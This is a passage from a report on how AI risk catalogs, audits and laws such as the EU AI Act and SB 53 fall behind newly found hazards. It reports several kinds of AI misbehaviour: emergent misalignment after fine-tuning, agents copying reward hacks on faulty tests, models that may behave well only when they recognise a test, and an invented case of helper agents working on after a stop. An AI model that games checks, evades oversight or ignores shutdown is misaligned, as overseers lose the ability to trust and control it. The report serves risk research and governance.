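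The experiment was about code, but while trying out the trained model, he asked it how well aligned it was with human values. It rated itself much lower than the original model did. His wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. They then asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, and at some point it gave a plainly hostile answer.

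Betley thinks they were very lucky. With 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, the effect is so weak that they would probably have missed it. Even with the full dataset, the final wording of the question about humans and AIs produces a misaligned answer only about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one such answer in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A tester who asks only once has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing. It takes 14 attempts to have an even chance of finding something and 45 to have a 90 percent chance.

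Before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and they rated the real ones "highly surprising", according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. These ratings are better evidence that experts did not expect the result than ratings collected afterwards, when many would feel they had known all along. The surprise was that such narrow training could have broad effects. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, and Yu and colleagues place a benchmark on that subject among the anticipated risks.

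The Repository's category "AI pursuing its own goals" can include the hostile answers, but it has no separate entry for their cause. An audit would therefore not show whether any law requires a company to retest a model after a customer fine-tunes it.

Later work suggests that an entry written in early 2025 would have been too narrow. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this area, describes models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 percent) were misaligned. After training on a taste for toilet humor, 47 of 1,039 (4.5 percent) were. These rates are similar to some that researchers had obtained with deliberately harmful data. An entry about "training on insecure code" would have excluded both cases.

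The effect may also be less stable than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost at once, but this turned out to depend largely on the length of the responses in the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should look for a general explanation in the training data instead of reporting more new behaviors. Such an explanation would also help catalog makers decide how broad the category should be, though they would still have needed someone to find the first example by chance.

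### Cheating that spreads among agents

Researchers can also learn about new hazards from carefully planned experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Vaid fixed the design and main predictions of each experiment in advance, so the experiments tested for a harm that had already been named.

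Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, labeled "accepted" if they had passed the tests and "rejected" if they had not. The record was empty in the first round, but 133 of 408 agents (33 percent) still cheated. Another experiment traced the increase to one sentence, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while team members who did not read it cheated in 4 of 68.

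Seeing another agent succeed at cheating had a stronger effect. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

How far this applies elsewhere is uncertain. About 80 percent of the 20,111 agents ran on one OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

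The Repository already had places for this risk, in its multi-agent category and under "AI pursuing its own goals", which includes reward hacking of this kind. Three other studies from 2026 had reported that reward hacking can pass between agents. But a company could test each of its models separately for reward hacking and appear to cover the risk while missing most of what Vaid found.

One part of the study was closer to exploration. Some agents in the networks cheated before any of their neighbors had, which copying could not explain, so Vaid ran another experiment to find out why. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, compared with none in teams of seven with an empty record. Seeing others fail honestly can therefore encourage cheating, which is easy to miss when testing only whether agents copy others' cheating.

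### Automated exploratory auditing

Reading everything an agent has done takes a long time, so researchers increasingly use other AI systems to explore a model's behavior. A typical setup has an auditor model, a judge model and a target, which is the model under test. The auditor receives a short instruction, such as "see what happens when the target manages a company's email", and invents a situation. It plays the user and the email system, and changes its approach depending on what the target does. The judge then scores the conversations, and people examine those with the highest scores.

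The main advantage of an automated auditor is that it can hold many more conversations than a person can. If a model does something harmful in one conversation in 1,000, a person who holds 50 conversations has about a 5 percent chance of seeing it. An automated auditor that holds 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance, if the situations it invents trigger the behavior just as often.

However, the judge can have the same problem as a fixed list. If it scores conversations for deception, flattery and sabotage, a conversation with some other problem will get low scores and nobody will read it. Researchers can also ask the judge to report anything strange, and can read a random sample of the low-scoring conversations. Vaid did something similar, with AI readers checking every submission that a detector had flagged and a random 10 percent of the rest. Those readers would have caught cheating that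 the detector missed, but they would have ignored other misbehavior because they were looking for one defined kind of cheating.

Another approach is to group conversations by similarity, without labels chosen in advance, and then look at what each group has in common. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts that shared the label "violent wrongdoing" split into separate groups, including practical planning and role-play. This could help catalog makers find categories that combine different kinds of prompts.

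The three models may also miss the same risks, especially if one company trained them in similar ways. A judge model trained to please users might rate another model's flattery as helpful.

### What exploratory tests miss

A strange result is useful only if someone recognizes that it might be a sign of harm. Betley followed up an answer that confused him, and he worries that other researchers come just as close to a discovery and miss it. Recognition may not be enough. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. It would help if testers recorded unexplained behavior before anyone decided whether it was harmful. Then a second odd result, perhaps from another team, would be easier to connect with the first.

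Red-teamers can also test only models that already exist. In the original experiments, GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, showed no emergent misalignment unless the question asked for code. A researcher who had only that model might have concluded that the danger was not real. Failing to find a behavior in this year's model is therefore weak evidence that next year's model will lack it. Horizon scanning has an advantage here because its participants can consider systems that nobody has built yet.

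Harm to society is even harder to find in a laboratory. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a model's internal workings, through its interactions with other systems and its surroundings, to its effects on society. Meaningful tests become more difficult at each step. Researchers could simulate a rental market to see whether pricing agents collude, but they could not observe a generation of bookkeepers losing their skills. Exploratory testing is therefore unlikely to fill gaps in areas such as inequality or the devaluation of human effort, which incident records also cover poorly.

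Finally, models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model voiced this suspicion in about 13 percent of the conversations in an automated audit. The true share could be higher, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of ordinary conversations, recognizes a fraction *q* of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will then see misbehavior at the rate

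(1 − *q*) × *r*.

If *r* is 2 percent and the model recognizes 13 percent of tests, the observed rate is 1.7 percent, which is close to *r*. If it recognizes 90 percent of tests, the observed rate is 0.2 percent, and testers need about 1,500 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior once, instead of the 150 they would need at 2 percent. If it recognizes every test, no number of conversations will reveal the behavior. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, failing to bring out a capability does not prove that the model lacks it.

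Testers can make their tests harder to recognize by basing them on real conversations instead of invented emergencies. This approach works well for tasks people already give to AI systems, but there are no real conversations to copy for uses that have not begun.

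## Revising catalogs and repeating audits

Incident records, expert panels and exploratory tests can reveal a risk that no catalog lists. Audits will keep missing it until somebody adds it to the catalog and scores the documents again. Editors can do this on a schedule, such as every quarter, or after events such as a new capability, a surprising test result or an incident.

### How long a risk waits for the next edition

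Suppose a team publishes new editions of its catalog at intervals of *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ months, which add up to *T* months, and a risk becomes ready for inclusion at a random moment in that time. The chance that this happens during interval *i* is *L*ᵢ/*T*, and the risk then waits *L*ᵢ/2 months on average for the next edition. Adding up the possibilities gives

mean wait = (*L*₁² + … + *L*ₙ²) / (2*T*).

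The mean wait between a risk being ready to list and the next edition of a catalog is the sum of the squared intervals between editions, divided by twice the sum of the intervals. The intervals are squared because more risks become ready during a long interval and each waits longer on average. The first four editions of the MIT AI Risk Repository were 4, 4 and 8 months apart, so the mean wait was (16 + 16 + 64) / (2 × 16) = 3 months. With the quarterly editions the team had planned, it would have been 1.5 months.

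The MIT AI Risk Initiative's index lists no edition after December 2025, so 12 months have passed since the last one. If a new edition came out this month, the mean interval between editions would be 4.3 months, and any further delay would raise it.

Even 4.3 months underestimates the time between changes that affect audits, because audits use only the 24 categories. Since the first edition, only the April 2025 edition seems to have added a category. The list of categories therefore went 8 months before that change and has gone at least 20 months since without another.

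| Editions counted | Intervals (months) | Mean wait (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, as planned | 3, 3, 3, … | 1.5 |
| Actual editions up to December 2025 | 4, 4, 8 | 3.0 |
| The same, if a new edition came out this month | 4, 4, 8, 12 | 4.3 |
| Only editions that added a category, if one came out this month | 8, 20 | 8.3 |

The formula covers only the wait after a risk is ready for inclusion. For the Repository, a risk is ready once somebody has described it in a broad framework and recommended that framework to the team. Suppose this takes 14 months from the first paper on the hazard. If the mean wait for the next edition is 3 months, the total delay is 17 months. Quarterly editions would reduce it to 15.5 months, and even daily editions would leave it above 14. If the team instead accepted papers on single hazards and this shortened the first stage to 2 months, the total would fall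 to 5 months without any extra editions.

### Waiting for a trigger

A team that also responds to triggers can add some risks sooner. If a fraction *p* of new risks set off a trigger and enter the catalog after *d* months on average, while the rest wait for scheduled editions *T* months apart, the mean wait is

*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *T*/2.

If a yearly catalog adds half of all new risks within a month of a trigger, the average delay is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.5 months, compared with 6 months for the schedule alone. But the delay for risks that set off no trigger is still six months on average. These probably include the gradual harms that incident databases and laboratory tests also miss, so a catalog that relied on triggers alone might never add them.

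The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of general-purpose AI, started as a yearly publication, with its first edition in January 2025. Later that year, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that no single annual report could keep up with the field and announced a shorter "Key Update". It came out on October 15 and a second followed on November 25, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025). PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced the second full edition on February 3, 2026.

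Without the updates, the average wait between a new finding and the next edition would have been about six months. The first update, on capabilities and risks, split the year into intervals of about 8.5 and 3.5 months, which reduced the average wait to 3.5 months. The second covered technical safeguards and risk management, so it probably did little to shorten the wait for newly discovered hazards.

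These updates could also help other catalogs. The MIT AI Risk Repository used the report's 2024 interim version as a source, and a team that read each Key Update as it came out would not have to wait for a full edition.

### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

Laws also contain lists of risks, and they are usually harder to revise than catalogs. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those that now run chatbots. It sorted AI systems mainly by intended use, for example in hiring or policing. A model that can screen job applicants, write code and draft letters has no single intended use, so it had no obvious place in the scheme.

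The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the AI Act, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the matter more urgent. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, more than four years after the Act was proposed. An auditor who used the proposal's high-risk uses as a list of risks in 2021 would have had no entry for these models, which became one of the law's main subjects.

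Article 5 of the final Act lists prohibited practices, and Annex III lists high-risk uses under eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 112*, an online text of the Act's review clause as adopted in 2024, the Commission must assess both lists once a year. By August 2, 2028, and every four years after that, it must also assess whether Annex III needs new areas.

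The lists also differ in who can change them. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the Commission can add a high-risk use by itself, but only within the eight areas and only if the new use is at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament and the Council have to pass an amendment to add a prohibition.

That report, from May 20, 2026, was the first yearly review. The Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, civil society and others, and examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD monitor had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. It found that almost half of the incidents were outside the Act's scope or already subject to other EU law. About 30 percent needed closer study. Of those, roughly two thirds concerned possible prohibitions and one third concerned high-risk uses.

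The method makes it unlikely that the review will find a risk early. The Commission set aside hypothetical incidents, and its incident data was almost a year old when the report came out. Most member states that responded wanted practical experience with the rules before changing the lists. That experience will now come later for the Annex III rules, which lawmakers have postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

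Companion and therapy chatbots show how a risk can be missing from both the list of prohibited practices and the list of high-risk uses. One member state and several other respondents raised them. The European Commission concluded that the most harmful ones might already count as prohibited manipulation, but that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed high-risk uses, and it decided to monitor them. None of the eight areas in Annex III clearly includes a chatbot that acts as a friend, so the Commission probably could not add one to the annex without new legislation.

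### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The review did find one potential gap in the prohibitions. Article 5 bans some AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but it did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission reasoned that these systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything.

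By the time the Commission reported this, negotiators had already agreed to close the gap. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had caused a worldwide scandal by producing sexual images of people without their consent. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* describes a political agreement on March 11 as a direct result of the scandal. According to the Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), Parliament and the member states agreed on the ban on May 7. The yearly review came out 13 days later. The Official Journal of the European Union published the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on July 24, and the ban took effect on December 2.

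This was fast for a law, but the incidents in the Commission's review date from May 2025 or earlier, so the harm was on record well before the scandal. Lawmakers also had an unusual advantage because they were already negotiating a bill to amend the AI Act. The Commission had proposed it in November 2025 to simplify the Act's implementation. Without that bill, lawmakers would have had to wait for a new proposal, even after a scandal of this size.

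### The EU code and California's law

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, each company compiles its own list of risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. A company that signs this part must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also list other risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, it must take into account incidents, near misses and other evidence, and then decide which of these risks are "systemic".

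That last step removes many candidates. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Even a serious hazard could therefore drop off the list if small, older models can also cause it.

The code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, but as part of the analysis of a risk the company has already identified. A strange result could still lead the company to add a new risk to its list, because the code treats assessment as continuous. It would be safer to require some testing before the list is complete.

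The code requires companies to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. They must usually send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. Each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. However, companies have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outside auditors may never see which risks a company considered and rejected.

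The four required risks change more slowly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years and will then invite companies to sign the new text. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had recommended regular reviews and, in rare cases, emergency updates. They also wanted the AI Office to set up a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier".

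California's SB 53 requires a yearly review, but it is about which companies the law regulates. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", which depends on training compute, and of two kinds of "frontier developer". The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on these definitions until June 1, 2026. The Legislature then decides whether to change them.

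The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" is not among the three. It requires a single incident to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A fault that cost a million people $2,000 each in separate incidents would do $2 billion of damage without meeting this definition, and no scheduled review would cover whether it should count.

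| List | Scheduled review | Mean wait for a review | Who can change the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk uses within the eight areas | Yearly | 6 months | The Commission |
| AI Act: prohibited practices | Yearly | 6 months | Parliament and Council |
| AI Act: the eight areas | Every four years | 24 months | Parliament and Council |
| EU code: the four required risks | At least every two years | Up to 12 months | AI Office, with companies' signatures |
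| SB 53: which companies it regulates | Yearly | 6 months | California Legislature |
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | None | No scheduled review | California Legislature |

### What revision costs

Each new category has to be scored for every document in an audit. Hung and colleagues audited 684 federal documents against 24 categories, so adding one category would require 684 new scores. Replacing the 24 categories with a list as detailed as AIR 2024, which has 314 risks, would require 214,776. A language model greatly reduces the work of scoring, but people still have to check the scores. People also have to prepare the catalog, and the MIT AI Risk Repository relies on a single author to extract and sort the risks for each update.

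Long lists are also difficult for expert panels to rate. If the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues had used twice as many categories and the experts had answered the same number of questions, each category would have received about half as many ratings.

A new definition can also make results from different years impossible to compare directly. If 40 of 200 laws mention a risk in 2026, its breadth is 20 percent. Suppose the catalog's editors then narrow the definition, and the 2027 audit finds a breadth of 18 percent. An auditor scores the 2026 laws again with the new definition and finds that only 30 mention the risk, or 15 percent. Coverage therefore rose from 15 to 18 percent, and the apparent fall from 20 percent came from the change in definition.

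Health statisticians handle the same problem by coding a sample of deaths under both the old and new editions of the International Classification of Diseases. AI auditors could do this more easily, because laws from earlier years are still available.

If an auditor switches to a newer language model for the second round of scoring, the results may also be harder to compare, because some of the difference may come from how the new model applies the definitions. The auditor can estimate how much by scoring a sample of the old documents with the new model.

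### Versions, provisional categories and exclusions

Most of these problems are manageable if the editors keep a clear record of changes to the catalog. Each category should have a permanent code, a version number, a definition and the date on which it took effect. If the editors split a category, each new category should get its own code and a reference to the old one. Permanent codes would prevent changes like Cisco's reuse of its jailbreak code for a different group of failures. Auditors should state which version of the catalog they used.

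Editors can update a catalog quickly and still keep it stable by maintaining two lists. They would revise the permanent categories once a year and could add provisional ones at any time, on weaker evidence. Each provisional category would expire after a set period unless the editors renewed it or made it permanent, so the list would not grow forever. The AI Act is stricter about removals from Annex III, since the European Commission must show that a use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not reduce overall protection.

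A provisional category makes little sense unless someone scores documents against it, which the main audits could do without much trouble. Mylius and colleagues already compare more than 1,000 documents with several lists they designed to be extended.

Auditors should also publish a list of the risks they know about but did not score, with a reason for each. The Repository's public record covers rejected documents rather than hazards. A list of excluded hazards would turn some missing categories into known omissions. As in nuclear safety, people can at least estimate how much a known omission might matter. The list would also discourage readers from assuming that a risk is covered because the audit reports no gap.

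### An example from test to repeated audit

The test and its results in this example are invented, but the 684 documents are those in the audit by Hung and colleagues.

In March 2027, testers ask an AI agent to organize a conference and let it start helper agents. After an hour they press stop, and the main agent stops. The next morning they find that two helpers kept booking hotel rooms all night. The test was meant to measure whether the agent stayed within its budget, but the testers record the odd result and repeat the test 40 times. Helpers keep working after the stop in 12 of the 40 runs, or 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 18 to 45 percent.

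They send a two-page report to the editor of a catalog. The Repository would reject the report under its present rules because it describes a single hazard, but this editor creates a provisional category, P-01, defined as harm from actions that AI agents continue to take after a person has stopped the agent that started them. A note explains that an agent resisting its own shutdown belongs under "AI pursuing its own goals". The editor records that the evidence comes from one team and sets a review for September.

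An auditor now returns to the 684 federal documents. Only nine mention multi-agent risks, but a rule about emergency stops could apply to helper agents without mentioning interactions between agents. She therefore has a language model score all 684 for P-01. She also has it score 50 of them again for multi-agent risks, to check that its scores still match the original audit.

The model flags 14 documents. Two people read all 14 and agree that three address the hazard. They also read a random 100 of the other 670 and find one that the model missed. At that rate, about seven of the 670 would address the hazard, for a total of about ten documents, or 1.5 percent. Because the sample is small, the true total could be from 4 to about 39, or 0.6 to 5.7 percent. Even 39 documents would be close to the coverage of environmental harm, which 38 documents mention.

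The auditor reports P-01 on a separate line below the original 24 categories, so the old results remain comparable. She adds the date of the test, because the drafters of a 2020 bill could hardly have known about the hazard. By May, two months after the test, readers have an estimate of a gap that the original audit could not have found. For multi-agent risks, eight months passed between the publication of a framework and an audit.

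In September the editor reviews the category. If other teams have seen the same behavior in other agents, P-01 can become permanent in the next yearly edition. If the behavior was a fault in one product that the developer has since fixed, the editor moves P-01 to the list of exclusions and never reuses the code. The false alarm would then have required 734 machine scores and 228 readings by people.
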